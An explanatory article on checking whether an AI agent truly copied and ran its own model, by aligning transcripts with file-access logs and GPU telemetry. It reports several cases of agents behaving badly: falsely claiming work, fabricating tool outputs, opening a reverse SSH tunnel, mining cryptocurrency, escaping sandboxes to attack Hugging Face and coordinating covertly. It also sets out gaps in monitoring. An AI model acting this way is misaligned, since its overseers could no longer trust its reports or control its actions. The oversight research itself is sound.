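# Aligning GPU telemetry timelines with agent transcripts and file-access records

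## The records left when a model is loaded and run

An AI agent may report that it copied a model, loaded the copy and ran it. Investigators can check this report by comparing the agent's transcript with two other records from the same period. One is a log of the files that programs on the machine opened or read. The other is a series of measurements from the machine's graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip on which most large AI models run. If the report is true, the three records should fit a single sequence of events in which a program reads a very large file, GPU memory fills, and the GPU stays busy while the new model is answering.

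An agent's report that it ran a model matters most when that model is a copy of the agent's own. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to make copies of itself that can spread across the internet. While running the tests, the institute also found models that declared a task finished without having taken any action. An agent may say the same thing whether or not the copy exists, but the two cases call for very different responses.

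### Terms

An agent is a language model joined to software, called the harness, that lets it act on a computer. The model writes a tool call, which is a command or request such as an instruction to run a program. The harness carries it out and returns the output, called the tool result, to the model, which then writes its next step. An agent transcript is the saved sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results.

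A model consists of an architecture, which fixes the kind and order of its calculations, and weights, the numbers that training produced. A checkpoint is the file or set of files that stores the weights. Its size is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used for each. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a model with 1.8 billion weights at two bytes each, which comes to about 3.6 gigabytes. According to *InstantInfer* (2026), Llama-3.1-405B takes up more storage than DeepSeek-R1 and loads more slowly because its weights use 16 bits each and DeepSeek-R1's use 8. An investigator who knows which checkpoint the agent claims to have loaded therefore knows roughly how many bytes should have moved.

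A GPU has its own memory, separate from the computer's main memory (host memory). A program normally has to load a model's weights into GPU memory before the GPU can perform inference, that is, run the model to produce output.

GPU telemetry is a series of measurements of a GPU's memory, activity, power and data transfer. NVIDIA, the main maker of GPUs for AI, says its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software collects measurements including the memory in use, the bytes the GPU receives over PCIe (the connection between the GPU and the rest of the machine), the share of cycles in which its processors were busy, and the energy it has consumed since the driver last loaded. Memory in use is a gauge, a value at a given moment, while energy is a counter, a running total. *DCGM Metrics*, a reference page for the cluster-management toolkit Omnia, lists a default sampling interval (the time between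 recorded measurements) of ten seconds.

Omnia labels every NVIDIA measurement with the host and the identity of the GPU. The label "modelName" holds the name of the GPU product, such as NVIDIA A100, not the name of the AI model. Neither NVIDIA's list nor Omnia's has a field for the file that a program loaded, the process that loaded it or the AI model that resulted.

A file-access record is any log, counter or file attribute that shows that a program opened or read a file. Some records give the file, the time and the process, while others give only a total byte count.

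### From checkpoint to first token

Most public knowledge of how a model loads comes from engineers who want to make loading faster. Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang timed the start-up of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, with 22 models and five runs of each experiment. On an H100 GPU, a Llama model with 3 billion weights took 20.32 seconds to become ready for requests. The timings exclude container start-up, remote storage and network delays, so loading may well take longer in practice.

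The serving process starts first. Before any weights move, it imports its libraries, checks which hardware is present, fetches the model's configuration, launches a worker that sets up access to the GPU, and loads the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered units (tokens) that a model processes.

Then the program opens the checkpoint and reads it. *InstantInfer* describes how vLLM and SGLang, another common serving program, copy the weights one tensor (one block of numbers) at a time from disk to host memory and from there to GPU memory. Kabakibo and colleagues measured load times of roughly half a second to one second for models of about 2 to 3 billion weights and nearly five seconds for one of 16 billion. Those times depended on a warm cache, meaning that Linux still held the checkpoint in host memory and did not need to read it from disk. When the researchers emptied the cache between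 runs, loading slowed markedly and the other steps hardly changed. With a warm cache, an investigator may see no change in the disk's read counters even though a program has loaded an entire model.

The route that weights take to the GPU also varies. A loader called Tensorizer can load them into the GPU without first placing them in host memory. *HydraServe* (2025), a serving system that extends vLLM, uses a separate prefetcher to place the model in shared memory, where a thread of the serving program picks it up. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) describes DeepServe, which loads models into host memory when it predicts that someone will request them. In designs like these, one program may read the checkpoint and a different one may load the weights into the GPU, possibly much later.

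GPU memory fills as the weights load. vLLM then compiles the model's code for the GPU and saves the compiled graphs on disk for later starts. Compiling and saving the graphs took 11 to 21 seconds across the models in the study, while loading saved graphs took 3 to 6 seconds. Newly written graphs suggest that the machine had not started that model in that configuration before.

The server next reserves memory for the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"). A language model generates text one token at a time, and the cache stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them. *Tangram* (2025) explains that the cache's size depends on the length of the text and the number of requests that the server handles together. Both vary from moment to moment, so servers reserve the memory in advance. vLLM decides how much to reserve by passing a dummy input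 through the model, measuring peak memory use and giving the cache the GPU memory that remains available. GPU memory use at start-up can therefore rise by much more than the size of the checkpoint.

In the last step before service, the warm-up, vLLM passes another dummy input through the model and records the resulting sequence of GPU operations as a "CUDA graph", which it can replay quickly later. This took between 0.9 and 1.5 seconds for the models that Kabakibo and colleagues compared. The GPU was the bottleneck only in the two stages with dummy inputs, and everything earlier depended mainly on the CPU. Loading the weights took only 7 to 10 percent of start-up time in their measurements, and *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* gives a similar 5 to 11 percent. A vLLM start-up should therefore appear in telemetry as a memory rise on a mostly idle GPU,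 with a short burst of activity near the end, before any user has sent a request. The absence of a burst does not rule out a load on another server, because *HydraServe* skips both dummy stages to save time and calculates the free memory from the model's dimensions.

When a request arrives, the model processes the whole prompt and then produces tokens one after another. GPU activity and power rise, but reported memory use may barely change because the server has already reserved memory for the KV cache.

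The table shows where each step leaves a trace if all three records are complete and the agent started the server through a tool call.

| Step | Agent transcript | File-access record | GPU telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving process starts | The command, and whatever the program printed back | Program, library and configuration files | Little or nothing; perhaps a small memory rise |
| Program opens and reads the checkpoint | Progress messages, if the tool result includes them | The checkpoint file, often with a time and sometimes a process | Nothing |
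| Data pass through host memory | Usually nothing | Nothing beyond the read itself | Nothing until the transfer to the GPU begins |
| Weights fill GPU memory | Progress messages | Nothing new | Memory in use and bytes received over PCIe both rise |
| Server reserves the KV cache | Progress messages | Nothing | Memory in use rises again |
| Warm-up runs | Progress messages, then a notice that the server is ready | At most, files of compiled code | A short burst of activity and power |
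| Request arrives | The request, if the agent sent it | Nothing | Nothing distinct |
| Model produces tokens | The text of the reply, if it came back to the agent | Nothing | Activity, power and energy use, without the text |

The file-access column is nearly empty after the weights have been read from disk, and the GPU column never identifies the model. Only the transcript can cover every step, and it consists entirely of text.

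### Read, loaded, run

The sentence "the agent ran a copy of the model" combines three claims, each of which can be true while the next is false: a program read the checkpoint, the weights were in GPU memory, and the model generated output.

Copying a checkpoint, backing it up or computing its checksum reads every byte of the file but doesn't need a GPU. UK AISI's benchmark treats obtaining the weights and deploying a copy on new machines as separate capabilities. Moving a checkpoint from one server to another would meet none of the requirements of its Recursive Replication task. In that task, the agent has to set up a copy that serves the weights and runs an agent script, and the test then checks whether that copy can do the same task.

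A lasting rise in GPU memory use, along with a PCIe transfer of about the size of the weights, would be evidence that the weights were in GPU memory. It would not show that the model was run, because a server can keep weights loaded for days without answering a request.

The dummy inputs make it harder to tell from GPU activity whether the model replied to anyone, because each one runs a real computation through the model's weights. A burst of activity a few seconds after a load is evidence that the model was working, but it does not show that the model replied to a request. Activity that starts when the agent sends a request and lasts about as long as the reply took to arrive would be stronger evidence of a reply.

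The investigator also needs to know which model produced the activity. The model that writes the transcript often runs far from the machine on which the agent acts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) put coding agents in isolated containers that could reach only the internet services the agents needed, including the model providers' inference services. The agents read files in the container, but the models that wrote their messages ran on the providers' hardware. In a set-up like this, telemetry from the local machine contains no trace of the agent's own model, so inference on a local GPU must come from something else, such as the alleged copy. The check is harder if the agent's model shares its GPUs with the copy, because every message the agent writes also produces activity and the investigator has to tell two sets of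 weights apart.

### Why a transcript does not prove execution

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was false. When challenged, it found that the script assigned the known answer directly and that the integral had never produced it. The account is a summary from OpenAI's automated monitor, and outsiders cannot check it against the transcript. A script like this can run without an error and print the right number, so anyone who looked only at the tool call and its result would think the computation had succeeded.

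An older OpenAI model, o3, made a cruder claim. Futurism reported in 2025 that the research company Transluce had caught o3 defending invented results by saying it had run computations on an external MacBook Pro and copied the outputs into ChatGPT.

False reports of this sort can have a mechanical cause. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined traces from 13 agents that worked with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, agents reported tool results without executing any call in 0 to 42.5 percent of traces. Much of this happened because the harness let a model write an action and a final answer together, then accepted the answer without running the action. People did not reliably notice. When three annotators marked 100 traces, their majority verdict conflicted with an automatic check in 18 cases, and in eight of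 those the agent had described a plausible result without executing a tool. The annotators had only loose task descriptions to judge by, and the rates come from one harness and from models that are now old, so the figures should not be applied to current agents.

However, newer models running in their makers' own software do misreport their work. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files and found that in 67.9 percent of runs the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the final response either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The misreporting was discovered from the transcripts, which is a good reason to rank logged tool calls and results above the agent's closing summary. The study sensibly counted a file as touched only if a line unique to that file appeared in a tool result, and did not count commands that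 merely named the file.

An investigator could apply the same standard to a model load. vLLM prints "Application startup complete" when it is ready, and that line in a tool result is better evidence than the agent's statement that the server is up. But this holds only if vLLM printed the line, and agents sometimes fabricate output. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour, the model GLM 5.3 FlashX met authentication errors during a shopping return, fabricated tool outputs and return numbers, and claimed success. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures in coding assistants, describes an agent that made up a Git commit history (the log of changes to a code base) to deflect blame for a fault. A harness that saves tool results separately from the model's messages guards against invented output, but not against a script that prints the expected line without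 loading a model.

Gurram addressed this problem by replaying 10,396 logged tool calls. His simulated tools gave the same output for the same input, so he could confirm every result. Loading a model again would not show whether an earlier load took place, so the only evidence is any traces that load left in the file-access record and the GPU telemetry.

There are three views on how closely those records must agree with the transcript, and the question is open to dispute. The most permissive view is that matching times are enough, because coincidence is unlikely if the read, the memory rise and the burst of activity follow the tool call in the right order and at plausible intervals. A stricter view is that entries in different records must be linked by identifiers, such as a process or container ID, rather than by time. The strictest view is that even linked records are unconvincing if they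 all come from a machine the agent could have tampered with, so some of the evidence must come from outside that machine.

No published investigation appears to have aligned all three records for an alleged self-copy. Researchers have run experiments in which agents copied model weights, but UK AISI's account of RepliBench, for example, does not mention comparing transcripts with file-access records or GPU telemetry.

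## The view that matching times across records is enough

People who investigate computer intrusions usually collect logs from systems that different people run for different purposes, sort the entries into one timeline, and check whether the events make sense as a single sequence. The systems seldom share an identifier, but nearly all record the time. On this view, an investigator can check an agent's account of a self-copy in the same way. If separately kept records repeatedly show the right events in the right order, the account is probably true.

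The argument for this view is that a false account would be unlikely to match the other records. Suppose a transcript contains a tool call at 14:02 that starts a server with a copied checkpoint. If the load was real, the file-access records should soon show the file being read, and the GPU telemetry should show a rise in memory use and a burst of activity. An invented load would cause none of these events, so if all three appear just after 14:02, something else must have produced them at that moment. It is easy to believe that this happened once, but not that it happened many times. If an unrelated event has a one in ten chance of falling inside the window where the investigator looks, the chance that five separate windows all contain one is 1 in 100,000, provided that the windows are independent.

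The records also have to be separate. A progress message in a tool result and the agent's later summary of it do not count as two records, because the agent may have just repeated the message. A firewall log or a server log at another company counts as a separate record if the agent cannot write to it.

### From firewall alerts to an agent

A case from Alibaba involved both an agent's transcripts and the misuse of GPUs. *Let It Flow* (2025) is the technical report on ROME, an agent model that a team there trained by reinforcement learning. The model attempted tasks in isolated sandboxes where it could run code, and the training software adjusted its weights based on how well it did.

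Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected an outside intruder or a misconfigured network rule. The violations then recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their system telemetry and training traces, they found that the suspect traffic "consistently coincided with specific episodes" (attempts at a task) in which the agent called tools and ran code. The corresponding model logs showed the agent issuing the tool calls that led to the traffic. In the most striking instance, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets someone outside the network control a machine inside it.

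The irregular timing of the alerts strengthens the argument. A nightly backup and a nightly training job can run at the same time for months although neither causes the other. Irregular alerts that repeatedly occur during the same kind of episode are harder to explain by coinciding schedules.

However, the team does not say how many alerts there were, how many fell outside such episodes, or how far apart two entries could be and still match. These omissions matter because an alert at a random moment would probably coincide with some agent's tool call. The report cites earlier findings that rollout, the phase in which agents act in their sandboxes, accounts for roughly 70 percent of the cost of this kind of training, and the sandbox manager it describes can run tens of thousands of environments at once. The word "specific" suggests that the team narrowed the match further. Even so, the timestamps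 only helped the researchers choose which logs to open. The case is convincing because the tool calls in those logs were of a kind that would produce the traffic.

There is less evidence about GPUs. The team also reports seeing the agent divert GPU capacity to mining, but the comparison of times involved network traffic, and the team does not say whether it used GPU measurements. Those measurements might not have helped much, because mining and inference both keep a GPU busy, so a rise in activity after a suspicious tool call could have come from either.

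### One intrusion, several sets of logs

An incident in July 2026 is a larger test because several organisations kept records of it. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of agents' ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion by correlating signals in its security telemetry, but did not know at the time which model was responsible.

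Hugging Face published its full reconstruction of the attack on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The agents had taken over a code sandbox outside both companies and used it as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while fighting off the attack. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reprints the company's summary of the method. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. They mapped the log entries to shell commands and evaluation submissions, then correlated the actions with Hugging Face's own logs from its dataset processors, its API and the pod (a unit of running software in a computing cluster) that the agents had entered.

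This comes closer than the ROME case to the check that a self-copy would need, because one log came from where the agents issued commands and the others came from where the commands took effect. The figure of 17,600 counts the actions that Hugging Face recovered. The summary does not give the number of these that also appeared in the platform logs, or how close in time two entries had to be to count as a match. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, so many may have left little for the platform to record.

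METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the same incident from OpenAI's side. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to leave messages in the cache of a software package repository. METR had a copy of this message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts. To check how much of the board's activity the transcripts covered, it drew 100 messages at random from 7 to 13 July, excluding shared files. It then had AI analysts, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, search every transcript for the action that wrote each message. The analysts found the exact tool call for 93. They linked six more to an agent, or to a script an agent had written, without finding the action, and could not trace the last one.

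METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. It estimated that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 percent of the activity, because parts of many transcripts were missing. One untraced message in 100 is statistically compatible with the agents' true share being slightly below 95 percent, so "well over" is a little too confident. The conclusion also warrants caution because METR found the AI analysts often unreliable and could check only part of their work.

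An earlier search gives some reason to trust the matches. METR at first had only about 285 transcripts. It sampled 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and found the writers of just three. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six. OpenAI then tried about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25 percent of them. Most of the right transcripts were missing from this small set, so the low rates suggest that the procedure doesn't simply match any message to whatever transcripts are available. It did well once METR had the missing transcripts, but METR had also refined its method by then, so the comparison is not clean.

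METR matched content as well as time. Its analysts looked for a tool call that would write a particular text, often one that contained the sender's chosen name. Matching time alone would not have been enough, because the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly one every six seconds. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and METR's estimates of those times were typically off by about 12 seconds where it could check them.

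METR also started with messages that were certainly on the board and looked for their origin in the transcripts. An investigator of a self-copy works in the opposite direction, from a tool call in a transcript to an effect that may not exist. METR's other work on the incident shows how often that can happen. When it built a second database of messages from the transcripts, it found about 110,000 that seemed distinct, far more than it had identified on the board. Some were duplicates, but METR expects that more of the excess came from messages that agents tried and failed to post. A tool call in a transcript is evidence of an attempt, and an investigator needs the record at the receiving end to find out whether the attempt worked.

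The accounts of the attack agree fairly well on its dates. Hugging Face counts roughly two and a half days of activity inside its infrastructure, which puts the start in the early hours of 11 July, counting back from the last recovered action. METR, working from OpenAI's data, places the first successful upload of a malicious dataset in the early morning of that day and the first remote execution of code on Hugging Face's servers in the afternoon. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* gives a third set of times, for uploads to two public repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen files. An outside monitoring platform recorded these uploads over about eight and a half hours, starting just after 17:00 UTC on 11 July, when the agents were extending their access. METR had seen Hugging Face's timeline, which it cites, but the three sets of records came from different systems.

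Hugging Face and METR agreed on the dates but disagreed about the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, which could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked.

Investigators often relied on content to decide whether two records concerned the same events. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found some credentials in its own investigation and asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident, although it had known of Hugging Face's breach since 16 July. In September, outside researchers decoded more than 80,000 of the agents' payloads from the public records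 of a link shortener. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face confirmed the payloads matched material from its own investigation.

Alibaba's team traced network traffic, METR traced messages, and Hugging Face traced commands, but none of them established that a copied model ran. Swarm traces came closest. It found that agents had tried to query language models through Hugging Face's inference services, but such requests go to models that someone else has already loaded.

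### Coincidence on a busy system

The main objection to matching by time is that a busy system produces some event to fit almost any claim. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 recovered actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. These add up to the 17,613 actions in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack. On 11 July the agents acted about once every 11 seconds on average, so a one-minute window would typically contain about five actions, whatever the investigator was trying to explain. By that afternoon roughly 700 agents were taking part, so even a correct match in time would not identify the agent responsible.

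A shared GPU server has the same problem on a smaller scale. Other users load models, backup programs read checkpoints, and scheduled tests keep the GPU busy. An investigator who searches a day of these events for a read, a memory rise and a burst of activity may well find a set that fits the transcript. Repeating the search makes a false match more likely. METR instructed its analysts to try again with creative methods when a search failed. That is reasonable when the target is a distinctive piece of text, but in a search by time alone it would mostly produce false matches.

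Defenders of the permissive view can reply that investigators rarely rely on a single match. Alibaba's team had violations that recurred across runs, and METR had tens of thousands of messages to sample from. But a self-copy may happen only once, so an investigator has to look for repetition within the event. If the agent sent its copy 20 prompts at irregular intervals, and the GPU became busy after each one and idle in between, the investigator would have 20 small tests of the same claim. Restarts would also help, because GPU memory use should fall when the server stops and rise when it starts again.

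The order of events is only weak evidence that they are related, since three unrelated events at random times will fall in any particular order one time in six. Order is more useful for ruling explanations out. For example, a rise in GPU memory that began before a tool call cannot have resulted from it if the clocks agree. The intervals between events are more informative. A small model should take seconds to load from a local disk, so a gap of 40 minutes between the file read and the rise in GPU memory would need an explanation, such as a program that had already loaded the weights into host memory.

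Coincidence is less likely when quantities match as well as times. If the transcript names a checkpoint with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, about 16 gigabytes should pass from storage to the GPU. An unrelated job might start in the same minute, but it would seldom also read 16 gigabytes and send 16 gigabytes over PCIe. The byte count therefore helps match the records, as message text did for METR, but it is far less distinctive because many models have similar sizes, whereas METR's messages could all differ. Memory in use is less useful for matching because it includes space reserved for the KV cache, and the disk counters may miss a read from a warm cache.

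These replies work well against chance but less well against a common cause, which is where the permissive view is weakest. Suppose the harness runs a GPU health check whenever an agent starts a new container, and the check loads a small test model. A file read, a memory rise and a burst of activity would then follow the agent's tool call every time, in the right order and at steady intervals. Further repetitions would only make the wrong conclusion look better supported. Alibaba's team faced a mild form of this problem when traffic coincided with training episodes. The traffic could have come from the agent or from the software that ran the episodes, and the researchers needed the tool calls themselves to tell which.

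An investigator who has only times and quantities can still check for a common cause, best of all by looking at what followed tool calls that had nothing to do with loading a model. If the same pattern appears whenever the agent starts an ordinary program in a new container, it is no evidence of a self-copy. It also helps to write down the expected events, sizes and intervals before opening the telemetry, and to count the misses as well as the hits. Of the three investigations, only METR's has a published figure for misses, which makes its 93 matches easier to weigh than Alibaba's "consistently" or Hugging Face's 17,600 actions.

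## The view that records must be linked by identifiers

In the health-check example, an investigator cannot determine from times and sizes whether the agent or its harness loaded the model, but a process ID often settles it. The operating system gives each running process this number, and many logs record it. If the process that read the checkpoint has the same ID as the process that holds the GPU memory, and the agent's shell started that process, then the health check is not the explanation. On the stricter view, an investigator should join two records only through a shared value of this kind, because it shows that the same program did both things, and a time match shows only that they happened close together.

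*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes a tool that combines agents' traces with operating-system records. Wong and Chen consider it unsafe to join the two by timestamp when several agents run at once, when agents share a process, or when a command passes through a shell before reaching the program that does the work. They also argue that a wrong link can do more damage than a missing one, because it can attribute one agent's actions to another. This is a realistic risk when some 700 agents are active at once, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

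### From the tool call to the reply

Suppose an agent issues a tool call that starts a vLLM server with a copied checkpoint, then sends the server a prompt on port 8000. The table lists the links between that tool call and the server's reply.

| Link | Shared value | Record that supplies it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call to shell | Tool-call ID and the shell's process ID | Harness log | The log has the command but no process ID |
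| Shell to server | Process IDs of parent and child | Process-creation log | The shell exits, and the system gives the server a new parent |
| Server to checkpoint | Process ID, with the file's device and inode numbers | File-access record | A separate program reads the file on the server's behalf |
| Server to GPU | Process ID | GPU driver's list of processes | A worker process holds the memory, or the IDs come from different containers |
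| GPU to telemetry | GPU serial number or unique ID (UUID) | Labels on the telemetry | The label is only "GPU 0", or the data come from another machine |
| Server to port | Process ID and port number | The system's table of open connections | A proxy owns the port and passes requests on |
| Port to reply | Response ID | Network trace and tool result | The agent saved only the text of the reply |

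An inode number identifies a file within a file system, and a device number identifies the file system. Together they are more reliable than a file name, because renaming a file within the same file system changes neither. But the system can reuse a deleted file's inode number for a new file, and a file inside a container may have different numbers from those the host records. A copy also gets a new inode, so supporting a claim of self-copying also requires linking the two files through a process that read the original and wrote the copy.

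The first link is often the hardest to establish. If the harness did not save a process ID, ExecWeave can optionally take the command from the tool call and look for a newly started process with a matching program name or arguments. By default the search lasts at most three seconds, and it stops earlier if the tool call finishes or the agent issues another command. If exactly one process fits, ExecWeave links it to the tool call and labels the link as an inference. If several fit, it makes no link.

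Wong and Chen tested this rule on artificial logs. ExecWeave correctly made no link when the logs showed several candidates. But when the researchers removed the true process and left one lookalike, ExecWeave could link the tool call to the wrong process. This could easily happen in practice, because ExecWeave's portable collector only takes snapshots of the running processes and can miss short-lived ones. It detected a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials when it took snapshots every 20 milliseconds, and in none of 30 when it took them every half second. It would rarely miss a model server, which runs for much longer, but it might miss the shell that started the server.

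A harness could avoid the guesswork by saving the process ID of every shell it starts. It could also put the tool-call ID in an environment variable, a named setting that child processes normally inherit.

### Process identity

A process ID is unique only among processes running at the same time. Linux assigns IDs in increasing order, returns to the low numbers when it reaches a limit, and skips any still in use. With the traditional limit of 32,768, a machine that starts three processes a second begins to reuse IDs after about three hours. Many current systems set the limit far higher.

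Suppose process 4821 reads the copied checkpoint at 14:02 to compute a checksum, then exits. At 17:10 another user's training job is assigned the same process ID and fills the GPU's memory. An investigator who joins the records by process ID alone will wrongly conclude that the same program read the checkpoint and loaded it onto the GPU.

Adding the start time distinguishes two processes that have the same ID. For them to share a start time as well, the system would have to run through its whole range of process IDs within one tick of the clock that measures start times, usually a hundredth of a second. However, Linux counts start times from the last boot, so both values can repeat after a restart. This is quite likely for services that start automatically, since they start in much the same order each time. The boot ID, a random value that Linux generates at each boot, removes this ambiguity.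 Together, the boot ID, process ID and start time identify one process on one machine in nearly all cases. Virtual machines restored from the same memory snapshot can share a boot ID, so saving the machine's own ID is useful too. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence agent collects the time of the last boot and a machine ID that persists across restarts, which together can nearly replace the boot ID if nobody saved it.

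Monitoring tools must also handle reused process IDs. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) built two versions of a monitor that marks the processes and files an agent has influenced. One version keeps the marks in a table indexed by process ID and must delete each entry promptly so the next process with that ID does not inherit the mark. The other attaches each mark to the kernel's record of the process, which disappears when the process ends.

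A process can replace its program with another and keep both its ID and its start time, so even a perfect process key does not identify a program. Shells often replace themselves this way with the last command they run. To account for this, Agent-Warden records each replacement as a new version of the process. An investigator whose log lacks these versions should check which program the process was running when it read the file.

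Containers cause a different problem because each usually numbers its processes separately. A server may be process 7 inside its container and process 48210 on the host. The agent's transcript will contain the first number, while the GPU driver's list will contain the second. Other containers on the machine may each have a process 7 too. Linux shows both numbers for a running process but discards them when the process ends. The instructions for Ingero (2026), a tool that traces GPU programs, avoid the mismatch by having users give its container the host's view of processes. If the agent had a container to itself, the investigator may need only the container ID, since it covers everything the agent started there.

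### GPU identity and misrouted telemetry

Some tools supply the process field that NVIDIA's and Omnia's telemetry lacks. According to its *AI/ML Observability* documentation, the monitoring tool Telegen records the GPU memory and processor activity of each process. An investigator can then tell whether an 18-gigabyte allocation came from the agent's server or another user's job.

The investigator must also know which GPU the measurements describe. "GPU 0" inside a container may be GPU 3 on the host. NVIDIA's agent collects a UUID and a serial number for each GPU, and these stay with the device. It also collects a bus ID, which gives the device's position in the machine, so a replacement card can have the same one. Some NVIDIA GPUs can be split into smaller partitions, and the record must then also include the partition's name.

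Correct labels don't help if the collector reads the wrong machine. Splunk's *NVIDIA GPU Metrics*, a set-up guide for its monitoring product, warns of this problem in clusters that run Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. Each GPU machine runs its own copy of the program that exports GPU measurements, but all the copies share one service name. A collector that uses that name may reach a different machine at each interval. The guide says this corrupts the figures for each GPU, including memory in use, and tells users to set the service's internal traffic policy to "Local" so that each collector reads only its own machine.

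An affected series could look like a model load. If one machine's GPU has 2 gigabytes in use and another's has 60, a collector that switches from the first to the second will record a rise of 58 gigabytes, although neither GPU has loaded anything. The next reading may fall back to 2, as if someone had stopped the server. Before interpreting a rise, an investigator should check that successive readings have the same GPU UUID. The investigator can also check the energy counter, which should not fall unless the driver has reloaded.

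### AgentSight and later tools

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known tool for observing an agent's model traffic together with its effects on the operating system. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel when a chosen event occurs. One program reads messages between the agent and its model by intercepting them in the encryption library, before encryption or after decryption. Another records new processes, file opens and network connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and its descendant processes.

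AgentSight then links the two streams in three ways. It follows the tree of parent and child processes, looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response, and matches file names, web addresses and commands in the response with those in later system calls. A second language model checks the combined trace for suspicious behaviour. This linking satisfies the stricter view only in part, because one of the three methods relies on timing.

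The researchers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight increased running time by 0.4 to 4.9 percent, with an average of 2.9 percent. In one of three case studies, a web page tricked an agent into sending a password file to an outside server, and AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37 that covered the whole attack. The other two involved an agent stuck repeating a failed search and a team of six agents that blocked one another's work. These cases show that the tool can reconstruct a sequence of events, but the researchers did not measure how many of its links were wrong. That error rate matters more when the links are evidence against an agent.

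AgentSight would help trace a self-copy up to the point where the server opens the checkpoint, but the paper does not describe tracing GPU calls. AgentSight would probably also miss the text of prompts sent to a local copy, because it reads messages from the encryption library and local model servers often use unencrypted connections.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, criticise AgentSight for watching only the agent's process tree and for relying on a short time window. Their tool competes with AgentSight, but both limits follow from AgentSight's design. AgentLoupe labels each new prompt sent to the agent's model and passes that label on inside the kernel. A child process inherits its parent's label. When a labelled process writes a file, the file receives the label, and so does any process that later opens the file, whoever started that process.

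In the main test of AgentLoupe, an agent wrote a malicious script and scheduled it to run later. The system's scheduler ran the script after the agent had finished, and AgentLoupe traced the resulting network connection to the original request. A copied checkpoint could carry a label in the same way to a server outside the agent's process tree. AgentLoupe increased running time by 4.5 to 8 percent in three tasks. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that labels may spread too widely, but they have not measured how often this happens or how often labels are lost. Agent-Warden also passes marks through files, and it overstates influence by design, marking a parent process when its marked child exits. Such a mark is a good reason to investigate a process, but it does not prove that the process used the agent's data.

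Tools that trace GPU calls come mainly from performance engineering. OpenTelemetry, an open-source monitoring project, has an eBPF tool that records when a program allocates GPU memory, copies data or launches computations through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface for its GPUs. The tool also records requests to model services, including Ollama, a program that runs models locally. Conference slides published by USENIX show that it uses Kubernetes to match each process ID to its pod. The tool's OpenTelemetry overview lists traffic to network file systems but no local file opens.

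Ingero joins CUDA calls to kernel events by process ID and timestamp. Its developer points out that some common libraries bypass CUDA's runtime layer and call the driver directly, so a tracer that covers only the runtime layer will miss their work. Tracers of CUDA calls also record when a program submits work, which differs from when the GPU finishes it. OpenLIT, another monitoring tool, has no completion signal from the GPU and shows the launch of a whole CUDA graph as one event. This is a problem for an engineer who wants to know why a model is slow, but it matters less to an investigator, who mostly needs to know which process submitted the work.

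Two research profilers trace the model server. *ProfInfer* (2026) records the process ID and time of individual operations in llama.cpp, a program for running models locally. *Herschel* (2026) records calls inside a production server along with the resulting CUDA calls and GPU activity. Combined, these tools could supply most of the links in the table, but no published tool appears to record an agent's tool calls, file opens and GPU calls together.

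### Late tracing and running services

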